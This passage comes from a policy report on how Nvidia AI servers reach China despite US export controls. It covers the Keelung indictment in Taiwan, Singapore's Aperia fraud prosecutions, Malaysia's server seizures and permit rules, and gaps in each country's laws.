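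The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) attributes the shortfall to Washington's difficult conditions and Beijing's reported reluctance to buy H200s while its own chip industry is growing.

### Do Chinese buyers still need smuggled chips?

Nvidia has long played down the demand for smuggled chips. In 2025 it called data centres built from them "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it won't service them (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition*, 2025). Nvidia also says Beijing has blocked imports of American AI chips to protect Chinese chipmakers (Asianet Newsable, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*). Together these statements imply that Chinese companies have little need to smuggle.

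Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. By October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson was calling the diversion found so far "insignificant", according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling*. In December Huang acknowledged the smuggling. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's computing power, "insignificant" is defensible relative to Nvidia's worldwide business. It is much harder to defend for China, where the same chips would make up about a third of the country's computing power.

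There is some evidence that lawful supply reduces smuggling. Grey-market demand appeared to fall in July 2025, when Washington allowed H20 sales again. But Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered. Companies may still want a chip that their government won't let them import. Alibaba alone sought permission to buy about 950,000 of the licensed chips, more than the United States approved for all Chinese buyers combined.

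Epoch AI says smuggled servers could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests buyers were paying a great deal to avoid the alternatives. At those prices, a smuggler could lose between a third and a half of all shipments and still recover the cost of the hardware.

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025, for which the hardware was public, had been trained on Chinese chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* that Chinese companies still train on cutting-edge Nvidia hardware.

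Nvidia's argument was stronger in mid-2026, when Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia and expect deliveries of H200s. The November 2026 rule restricted large-scale renting, and Nvidia has stopped the H200 shipments. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei would have to increase production enormously to fill the gap. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

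## Taiwan's export controls and the Keelung case

Most AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan, so Taiwanese customs officers are usually the first who could stop one on its way to China, but they have had little legal authority to do so. As of December 2026, Taiwan's trade law still does not make it a crime to send an AI server to China without permission, although the government has committed to tighter controls in a trade deal with the United States. When prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought charges in August over 74 servers that had reached China, the charges were forgery and breach of trust.

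### What the Foreign Trade Act covers

Under the Foreign Trade Act, the Ministry of Economic Affairs decides which goods count as strategic high-tech commodities, broadly those with both military and civilian uses. Exporters need a permit for them from the ministry's International Trade Administration. Exporting them without a permit is punishable by up to five years in prison if the destination is a "controlled area", and by a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (about $92,500) if it is anywhere else, UDN reports. The authorities can also suspend a company's right to trade for up to a year or cancel its registration, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki.

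Taiwan lists China as a controlled area, along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The restrictions cover more than 10,000 kinds of goods for the other five countries but only twelve for China, all of them chipmaking equipment such as lithography and etching machines, according to NOWnews今日新聞's *立委要求加嚴中國產品出口限制 龔明鑫同意重新盤點* (2026). The campaigner Lai Chung-chiang, quoted by 聯合新聞網, blames the government of Ma Ying-jeou, president from 2008 to 2016, for taking China off the list except for those twelve items. The head of the trade agency says the controls on those items were meant to protect the competitive advantage of Taiwan's industry. That would explain why they don't cover AI servers, since Taiwan wants to sell servers, whereas lithography machines help Chinese rivals of its chipmakers.

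Taiwan's export control list has no equivalent of 3A090, the US category for advanced chips, as the law professor Lin Ching-fu pointed out at a parliamentary hearing covered by 聯合新聞網. But customs demanded a strategic-goods permit for B300 servers in the Keelung case, so officials evidently treat some AI servers as controlled under another entry. Encryption is a likely candidate, because it also brings many complete servers under US control categories. An exporter who ships without the permit risks only a fine, whether the server goes to Tokyo or Shanghai.

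Taiwan also has an entity list, which names more than 11,660 organisations and people. In June 2025 it added the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC, so Taiwanese firms now need a permit to supply them. Experts quoted in *Taiwan puts companies behind China's AI ambitions on export control list* (Liu, 2025) called this largely symbolic because US restrictions already covered both companies. The listing does little to stop smugglers, because they don't name Huawei as the buyer.

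### The Keelung indictment

While investigating drug smuggling, the coast guard found that a man surnamed Yu, who ran a customs-clearance firm, had used false papers to export AI servers, according to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. Prosecutors ordered the first searches on 20 May 2026 and on 24 August indicted eight men for breach of trust and forgery.

Some reports give nine defendants. According to the prosecutors' statement, as reported in Taipei Times (2026), the ninth man was charged in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor. The owner of Flying Tiger Technology, the Taiwanese dealer that bought the servers, is on the run and is not among the nine. One defendant has confessed, but the allegations have not yet been proved in court.

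The table draws on the two fullest accounts of the indictment, 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* and Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

| Defendant | Alleged part | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Chang, manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Sought Nvidia's approval for the order and hid the lack of space | 5 years |
| Lin, sales manager at Supermicro Taiwan | Coached the buyer on the review process | 5 years |
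| Wang, sales manager at Supermicro Taiwan | Found out about the sales and took a share | 5 years |
| Wang, head of the trading company Long Wins | Brought in a second Chinese customer | 5 years |
| Chen, president of Flying Tiger | Made the false end-user statement | 3 years |
| Tsai, project manager at the data-centre company Chief Telecom | Helped fake a rented server room | 3 years |
| Yu, head of a customs-clearance firm | Handled the exports | 18 months |
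| Lu, chief executive of the distributor Albatron | Advanced the money and introduced a Chinese customer | Leniency, after confessing |

Nvidia and Supermicro had rules that should have prevented the sale. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers and declare the end user and end use, and could not resell the servers. For orders of eight or more servers, staff from both companies had to visit the site. Prosecutors have not identified how Flying Tiger got onto the approved list. They say its two top executives began planning in February 2025 to send servers to China through a company in Japan.

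Flying Tiger ordered the servers through Albatron, which put up the money, so Supermicro did not check the source of Flying Tiger's funds. On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president declared that the company was the end user and would install the servers in Taiwan, in a room rented from Chief Telecom. The inspection took place two days later. The supposed lease was only a price quotation, and Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. Even if each server drew only 14 kilowatts, as an older B200 server does, together they would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Chang and Lin allegedly knew about the shortfall and hid it from the colleagues who came with them. The Business Times reported in *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* that Chang then told Nvidia executives the inspection was complete.

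Supermicro had not yet delivered any servers, so the inspectors could only look at a room. It then delivered them in batches of 2, 64 and 64, so both companies could have checked that each batch was running before releasing the next. Instead, Focus Taiwan reports, Flying Tiger's executives obtained the second batch with another false statement.

Their intended buyer could not pay, so Lu introduced a Chinese customer. The head of Long Wins, who had a Chinese customer of his own, learned from his contact at Supermicro that Albatron had servers for sale and introduced the customer to Lu. The contact hinted to Lin that he knew where the servers were going, and Lin allegedly gave him a share of the profits to keep him quiet.

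| Date in 2026 | Servers | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia |
| February, in two shipments | 24 | Through Indonesia |
| April | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | Declared for Japan |

The last shipment failed because customs officials noticed something odd and asked for the strategic-goods permit. Yu applied for one with supporting documents assembled from Supermicro's web pages, but the case was discovered before the trade agency approved the permit.

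If each server held the usual eight GPUs, 592 GPUs reached China, equivalent to about 1,500 to 2,000 H100s depending on the measure. That is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025.

Prosecutors put Flying Tiger's illicit gains at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 a server. If it paid between $400,000 and $550,000 a server, its customers paid roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as much, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of black-market prices. The two Supermicro managers received sales bonuses of a little over $30,000 and $60,000 for completing the orders. Those bonuses evidently rewarded a sale that broke Supermicro's rules, whereas an Nvidia spokesperson said Nvidia's own employees have "every incentive" to ensure that customers comply with the law.

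Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees, according to AP (2026).

### Why the charges were forgery and breach of trust

A person commits breach of trust by betraying someone whose affairs he manages, so in this case the victims are Nvidia and Supermicro. Prosecutors said the companies suffered damaged reputations, falling share prices, compulsory inspection of their exports, and penalties owed to customers for late deliveries. The case drew attention because China acquired the chips, but prosecutors do not have to prove that for either offence.

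Prosecutors could bring these charges because the scheme involved insiders and false documents. Suppose instead that a Taiwanese dealer bought B300 servers without promising anything about resale, then truthfully declared them for export to Shanghai. Without a US licence, the export would break US law. But because the dealer had betrayed no employer and forged nothing, the most he would face in Taiwan is a fine of NT$3 million and a suspension of trading rights. Flying Tiger allegedly made about 200 times the maximum fine.

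Prosecutors are seeking a five-year sentence for Chang, which is also the maximum under the Foreign Trade Act for exports to a controlled area. Adding AI servers to the China list would therefore not lengthen his sentence on that count, but it would make similar cases easier to bring because prosecutors would no longer need to show that somebody had harmed a company.

### The plan to make it a crime

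The United States and Taiwan signed their Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026. According to the economy ministry's account in 聯合新聞網, Taiwan agreed to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also agreed to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule and to enforce them with both criminal and administrative penalties. As of early July, Taiwan's legislature had not approved the agreement.

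Bloomberg reported in June that Taipei was considering controls on AI chip sales to China (*Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, Taipei Times, 2026). The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed the plan on 12 October. He said the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the controlled list, which would make shipping them to China a criminal offence, but he gave no date (*Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, The Straits Times, 2026).

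Legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party want to go further and write the ban into the act itself. Their bill, described by 聯合新聞網, had a hearing on 2 November.

| | Law in December 2026 | Ministry's plan | Legislators' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server sent to China without a permit | Fine of up to NT$3 million, if the server is on the strategic list | Up to five years in prison | Up to ten years, and possibly a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million |
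| Server sent through a third country | The same fine | Open to argument | The same penalty as for a direct export |
| What it needs | Already in force | A notice from the ministry | A vote in the legislature |

The ministry prefers to use a notice that covers high-end chips and advanced computing first and machine tools later, 聯合新聞網 reports. Several lawyers and academics at the hearing agreed that the existing act gave the ministry enough power. A notice is easier to revise as chips change, but the bill deals better with the Keelung routes. Of the 74 servers, 58 went to another country first, and under the existing wording a defendant could argue that he had exported them to Indonesia or Japan. The bill would also let courts confiscate the proceeds. Lin Ching-fu wants fines tied to the value of the goods, because current fines would not deter anyone in a case the size of Supermicro's.

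Even a notice requires agreement across the government, because the National Science and Technology Council has to decide which chips to cover and the finance ministry runs customs. Kung promised in June to act as soon as possible, but on 6 December his ministry said it was still studying wider controls, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan working with US to investigate transshipment of AI servers to China* (2026). By then, several other suspected transshipment cases were under judicial investigation.

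### What Taiwan's customs can and cannot see

Taiwan has an enforcement advantage over every country further along the route because it often has the server maker's records as well as the goods. The same Taiwanese prosecutors could reach the Supermicro office that held Flying Tiger's end-user statement, the room where the servers were supposed to run and the firm that declared the exports. An Indonesian customs officer would have seen only a shipment from a Taiwanese trader.

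Flying Tiger had told Supermicro that the servers would stay in Taiwan, so the first export in January already contradicted its statement. Supermicro had the statement and customs had the export declaration, but nobody compared the two in time. If server makers gave customs the serial numbers of machines sold for use in Taiwan, an officer could check them against machines leaving the country. This check would fail if the exporter lied about the contents and nobody opened the boxes. Investigators in Keelung suspected early on that the declared models or final destinations were false, according to 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器案非法出口案 基檢第2波行動聲押3人 法院傍晚開庭審理*.

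Taiwan's advantage mostly disappears when the buyer is abroad. A declaration for a Malaysian cloud company names the importer, but customs in Taiwan cannot tell from it who controls the company or whether the servers will move again after six months. The economy ministry acknowledges that Chinese companies can get around border controls by renting computing power. It also says that smuggling high-performance chips is extremely hard to prevent because they are small and valuable.

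### Who carries the burden

The ministry plays down the paperwork that the November 2026 rule creates for Taiwanese manufacturers. It says in 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026) that they mainly build to order, so the American customer that places the order applies to BIS for the licence. This describes contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta fairly well, but it fits Gigabyte less well because Gigabyte sells servers under its own name. According to 蕃新聞's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), Gigabyte has put some orders for Southeast Asia on hold until it has export licences, and the region accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business. Gigabyte says demand has not fallen. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are assessing how the new licences will affect their delivery times.

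The ministry says many smaller companies lack an internal compliance programme and struggle to recognise a suspicious deal. It held 18 briefings in 2026 to remind companies of their duty to check customers. Lawyers at the November hearing doubted that a small Taiwanese supplier could trace where its customers' customers send a chip, 聯合新聞網 reports. They wanted the law to distinguish exporters who knew about a diversion from those deceived by a buyer, and to provide a way to appeal. Their reason was that a penalty on one shipment worth $2 million to $3 million could threaten a company's survival. TSMC sent three representatives to the hearing, but they did not speak.

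The lawyers' distinction is fair, but an exporter should not be able to escape blame by asking no questions. US law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. A similar test in Taiwan would protect a supplier fooled by a forged lease, but not one that never asked for a lease.

Companies with staff in China also face pressure from Beijing, which introduced rules in April 2026 for retaliating against foreign sanctions. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warns that Taiwanese engineers based in Shanghai could face prosecution or bans on leaving China.

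Nvidia and Supermicro disagree about who should do more. Days after authorities stopped the 56 servers, Jensen Huang was asked in Taipei whether Nvidia could prevent such cases. He said Nvidia explained the rules rigorously and that Supermicro had to improve. Supermicro replied that its policies matched those of companies like Nvidia and called for industry-wide solutions. Three months later, prosecutors indicted employees of both companies.

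## Singapore and Malaysia, and what their laws can stop

Prosecutors in Singapore, like those in Keelung, have based their AI server cases on lies told to suppliers. Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce American export controls, but it prosecutes fraud and breaches of its own law. Malaysia has gone further and, since July 2025, has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or ship them through the country. In 2026 its customs officers seized 102 servers that lacked one.

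No court has yet ruled on the Singaporean charges, and Malaysian customs has not publicly named anyone in connection with the seizures.

### What Singapore's strategic goods law covers

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 requires a permit to export, transship, broker or carry in transit any goods on a government list. Trading without the permit or giving false information about the goods is a crime. Singapore aligns the list with four international agreements, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). The broadest, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. The others cover missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons.

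The American chip controls are not based on any of these agreements. Tan told parliament in February 2025 that they were unilateral and that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them. Wassenaar's members include Russia and decide by consensus, so they are unlikely to adopt the US thresholds soon.

An AI server therefore doesn't need a Singaporean permit just because its processing power exceeds the American limit. It may need one for another reason, such as encryption, as some servers evidently do in Taiwan. The Singaporean government's statements contradict Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, which lists Singapore among the countries with controls similar to Malaysia's.

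Companies in Singapore are still expected to take foreign controls into account. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), a circular, encourages traders to check who their end users are and to watch for abnormal shipping routes, but does not make it an offence to skip those checks. It threatens action only against companies that use fraud or dishonesty to evade the controls that apply to them.

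### The Aperia case

The main prosecution began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The officers were investigating 22 individuals and companies.

| Date | Defendants | Main charges |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming | Defrauding suppliers of servers |
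| 2 April 2026 | Jenny Lim | Conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell |
| July 2026 | The same four people, three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | Further counts of fraud; money laundering for Wei, Woon and Lim; fraudulent trading for Li |
| 13 November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Money laundering, by acquiring 917 servers from Aperia |

Wei was chief executive of Aperia International, Woon its head of sales and Lim its chief financial officer. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it ordered. The US headquarters test took effect in November 2023, so an order that named a Chinese end user would have needed a licence.

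Li's case concerns a different buyer, Luxuriate Your Life. In November 2023 he allegedly told Supermicro that he worked for the company and that it would keep the servers and lease them to others. The police say he controlled the company. At a bail hearing in March 2025, prosecutors put the alleged fraud at about US$250 million for Wei and Woon and US$140 million for Li, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025).

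Wei allegedly used about S$38 million from the fraud to help buy a bungalow for about S$55 million (US$43 million). The police have barred him from selling it, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026). Wei has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived". Aperia also denies the allegations. Gao reports in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* that the other three individuals had not said by early July how they would plead.

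The November charges reach companies further down the chain. Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly bought the 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global. Prosecutors treat the servers themselves as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, so a later buyer can be guilty of laundering if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were. Neither company is accused of lying to Dell or anyone else.

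Under this approach, a corporate buyer faces a fine on each count of up to S$1 million or twice the value of the criminal benefit, whichever is greater, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which draws on Channel NewsAsia, puts the value of the servers at more than US$100 million. If the court counted their full value as the benefit, the maximum fines would exceed US$200 million. In Taiwan, by contrast, the maximum fine for exporting a server to China without a permit is about $92,500.

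The 917 servers were probably not all powerful AI machines. At US$100 million in total, they would have cost an average of about $109,000 each, well under half of what Earthmade allegedly paid for an eight-GPU H100 server. Many may have had fewer or weaker GPUs, or none. The Singaporean authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, although Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes all of them as containing restricted Nvidia hardware.

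### The Dell servers in Shanghai

The charges do not specify where Aperia's servers ended up. Bloomberg traced 22 of them to Shanghai, according to Business Today. Dell had sold the machines, which contained H800s, to Aperia Cloud Services, which was then one of Nvidia's official cloud partners. They later appeared in documents that a Chinese company, Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, submitted to the Chinese authorities. A person familiar with Dell's sale confirmed that the serial numbers matched.

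Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, founded Shanghai Longteng. She passed her stake to her sister in 2017, according to ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР*. Bloomberg could not establish whether Huang had any part in the deal. It is also unclear how the servers reached China.

The 22 Dell machines were among 193 servers in Shanghai used as security for loans in January 2026. The others were 52 Supermicro servers with H100s or H200s and 119 servers from Gigabyte. All 193 together were worth 485 million yuan, or about $73 million.

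Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia International in February 2025 because of "unauthorized diversion concerns". The raids took place that same month, so it is unclear whether Dell's own checks or the arrests prompted the decision.

If Bloomberg's account is right, it is the strongest public evidence that hardware from the Aperia orders went to China, but it doesn't show what happened to the rest of the orders. Prosecutors have not said whether the 22 servers are among those in the charges. None of the charges is for smuggling, although ServerNews describes them that way.

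### What a fraud charge has to prove

Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, explained that fraud means making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). In the Aperia case, prosecutors have to show that the defendants told suppliers an Aperia company would be the end user, that this was false, and that they said it dishonestly. They do not have to show that the servers contained restricted chips, that anything reached China or that anyone broke American law.

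The alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global are therefore valuable evidence. A company that sold 917 servers to two other firms was evidently not the end user, wherever the servers went next, and prosecutors can prove the sales with invoices and bank records in Singapore. If the defendants argue that Aperia meant to keep the servers and changed its mind, the 41 separate sales over ten months would make that hard to believe.

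It is much harder to prove that someone lied to Singapore's customs about a final destination. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that customs documents might have been inaccurate, but none of the charges announced since then is for a false customs declaration. To prove one, the police would need to know where the servers went after Malaysia, and Shanmugam said, "We have no visibility beyond our borders." This has also held up the Megaspeed inquiry, in which police have been trying to find out whether servers declared for Malaysia went on to another country.

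Fraud charges also leave many resales unpunished. Suppose a Singaporean trader tells its supplier that it buys servers to resell, then sells them to a Malaysian company that sends them to China. The trader has deceived nobody, so unless the servers are on the strategic goods list for some other reason, it has probably committed no offence in Singapore, even if it guessed where they were going. US law might treat that guess as knowledge. A buyer that intends to keep its servers but sells them a year later when prices rise is in a similar position.

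The offence can be harder to prove when the supplier's staff are involved. Prosecutors in Manhattan and Keelung allege that Supermicro employees helped buyers pass the company's checks. A defendant in Singapore could argue that the supplier was not misled because its salesman knew the truth, although the salesman's colleagues might have been misled. Singaporean prosecutors have not accused any server maker of wrongdoing.

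Where fraud does apply, each count carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term is four times that under Taiwan's trade law. Shanmugam said in 2025 that Singapore's laws were adequate for its domestic situation and that the difficulty was enforcement, but he did not rule out changing them.

### Malaysia's export permit

In early 2025 Malaysia took much the same position as Singapore. After the Singapore arrests, Malaysia's trade ministry said it honoured multilaterally agreed trade rules, according to Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*. Washington then asked Malaysia to watch shipments of Nvidia chips more closely. Gao and Hawkins report in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* that Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then the trade minister, said the Americans wanted to be sure that servers reached the intended data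 centres and did "not suddenly move to another ship".

That July the ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. It used a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's own list of strategic items. The requirement applies both to a server that a data centre in Johor sells abroad and to one that is only transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur.

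Even an honest exporter needs a permit, so the requirement covers cases that a fraud charge cannot. Customs can also hold goods without finding out who lied. The meaning of "US origin" could be disputed in court, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and an exporter might argue that they are Taiwanese even though an American company designed them. Malaysian customs evidently rejects that reading, since it has treated servers that arrived from elsewhere in Asia as needing a permit.

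### The 2026 seizures

On 5 June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $13 million, in a shipment described as computer components. On 15 October they found another 30, declared as electronic components and worth about $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

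Both shipments were in the airport's free trade zone. The October servers were in transit between two Asian countries, so they were never meant for a Malaysian data centre. Customs said the smugglers had routed them through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the final leg. It did not name either country or say which chips the servers contained.

The October servers come to about $407,000 each, which is roughly consistent with eight-GPU Blackwell machines. The June servers come to only about $180,000 each, so they were probably older or smaller, unless someone undervalued them.

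Customs believes the same syndicate was behind both shipments. Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that customs has linked at least five cases to the group, with seizures totaling more than RM100 million (about $25 million). The June and October shipments account for nearly all of that, so the other three must have been small.

If every seized server held eight GPUs, Malaysia stopped 816 GPUs in the two raids. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about 280,000 chips to China in 2025, so the raids caught the equivalent of about 0.3 percent of that number. Losses on that scale would barely affect a smuggler's break-even price. They matter more to the people who handle the cargo. A Malaysian company that helped with the October shipment has already had to answer questions.

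### The Gigabyte rack

No one stopped a much larger machine from leaving Malaysia. In November 2026 a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Bloomberg's reporters found the rack's serial number in the loan filings and entered it into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the maker, according to The Straits Times. Megaspeed imported such racks for a little over $3 million each, so the bank probably took other equipment as security too.

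Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. On 30 November its spokesperson, Vincent Liu, said the company had traced it to a Malaysian customer, which had received it as a sample unit in late 2025. Smaller deliveries followed. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte had obtained the necessary export permits and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Liu did not name the customer, but said Gigabyte had asked it for an explanation and would stop supplying it if a breach was confirmed.

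Malaysia's permit requirement was already in force by late 2025. If the rack travelled from Malaysia to Shanghai, its exporter needed both a Malaysian permit and an American licence. A few days before Gigabyte's statement, Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said his country had not approved the Nvidia shipments then under suspicion, though he was not speaking about this rack specifically.

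A GB300 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. That size does little to prevent smuggling if nobody checks the description on an air waybill or notices that a rack has left its data centre, though Jensen Huang once said such systems were too big to smuggle. The evidence on both the Gigabyte rack and Aperia's Dell servers came from Chinese borrowers who needed to describe their collateral, and could do so because holding the hardware is not a crime in China.

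### Does Malaysian law forbid re-export?

The Rakyat Post wrote on 30 November that the Malaysian government "admits it lacks specific laws to stop physical chip re-exports", but the article quotes no official saying so. The claim is hard to reconcile with Malaysian law, which requires a permit to send a US AI chip out of the country. Customs had enforced that requirement twice in the previous six months.

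Officials have described a lack of control over what happens before chips are exported. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A company can therefore import a thousand servers without telling the trade ministry what they are for, and the ministry has no register that would show if some went missing.

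*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, "cannot see what law" an investigation of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would rely on. He was talking about domestic use, where a company buys GPUs for its own data centres. Malaysian law does not forbid that, even if the customers are Chinese. Johari said re-exports in breach of the restrictions would deserve further scrutiny.

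Malaysia also required no AI chip permit for a truthfully declared re-export before July 2025. The Aperia shipments and most of Megaspeed's recorded deliveries to Malaysia took place before then. The trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether lawfully. It could find that servers went to China in early 2025 and that sending them broke no Malaysian law.

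Malaysia has since told data centres that use chips of five nanometres or below, which come from the most advanced factories, to follow the November 2026 rule. The instruction makes the government's wishes clear, but an operator that ignored it would be breaking American law, and what a Malaysian court could do about that is uncertain.

### The planned disclosure law

Johari said in November that the government was drafting a law to close some of these gaps. Data-centre operators and large cloud companies would have to disclose their identities, site locations, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, brought in GPUs and re-exported them unused, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. The proposal, still in draft in mid-November, is separate from the Digital Infrastructure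 (Data Centre) Bill.

The ministry could then compare the GPUs an operator imports with the electricity it uses, much as US officials compared Megaspeed's imports with its data-centre capacity. If a site used less power than its servers should need, inspectors would have reason to visit it.

The plan would work best if the ministry compared operators' figures with customs records, since a company that intends to re-export servers might leave them out of its report. The law would help Malaysia find missing servers. As Johari described it, however, it would not require operators to name the customers who rent their computing power, so it would do little about remote access.

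He told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, and asked the United States for a list of buyers. His claim is only partly convincing, because Bloomberg itself counted Megaspeed's imports from Malaysian trade records, and Malaysian customs must hold at least as much information about other importers. The ministry seems to lack a system that distinguishes AI servers from ordinary computers and links each delivery to a data centre.

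### The two countries compared

| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Main offence | Lying to a supplier or an official; trading listed strategic goods without a permit | Exporting, transshipping or carrying US AI chips in transit without a permit |
| Main agencies | Police Commercial Affairs Department; Singapore Customs | Customs; the trade ministry, which issues permits |
| Power to inspect | Police and customs can raid premises and seize records when they suspect an offence | Customs can open cargo, including in free trade zones; officials make verification visits to data centres |
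| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both for each count of fraud; up to 10 years for laundering | Prison or fines under the Strategic Trade Act; so far, the known result is seizure of the goods |
| Duty to report | Traders declare their cargo; checks on end users are encouraged | Traders declare their cargo; no import licence and no duty to name a data centre's end users; disclosure of GPU imports planned |

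Shipping a server from Singapore through Malaysia to China could break Singaporean and Malaysian law at different points. Singapore can punish the buyer that lied to get the server, though its police can spend years on the case after the hardware has gone. Malaysian customs officers can stop the server at the airport, but they have to identify the shipment before it leaves.

### Why both governments are cautious

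Singapore's trade is worth three times its economic output, and its government does not want to enforce each new rule that a large country issues. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that 200 countries could each impose their own controls. He argued that a small state has to rely on rules that many countries have agreed, and that he needs to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington".

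He also gave reasons to act against evasion. Singapore itself needs advanced chips, and a reputation for helping smugglers could make them harder to get. Prosecuting fraud lets Singapore punish dishonest traders without committing to the American rules.

Malaysia has more money at stake in the data centres themselves. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia also trades more with China than with any other country. That trade came to RM541.9 billion in 2025, or 17.7 percent of Malaysia's total, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

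Even so, the economic damage from stricter controls might be modest. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the Malaysian bank CIMB expects them to reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The political damage could be greater. Head Topics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers* reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and making chips there.

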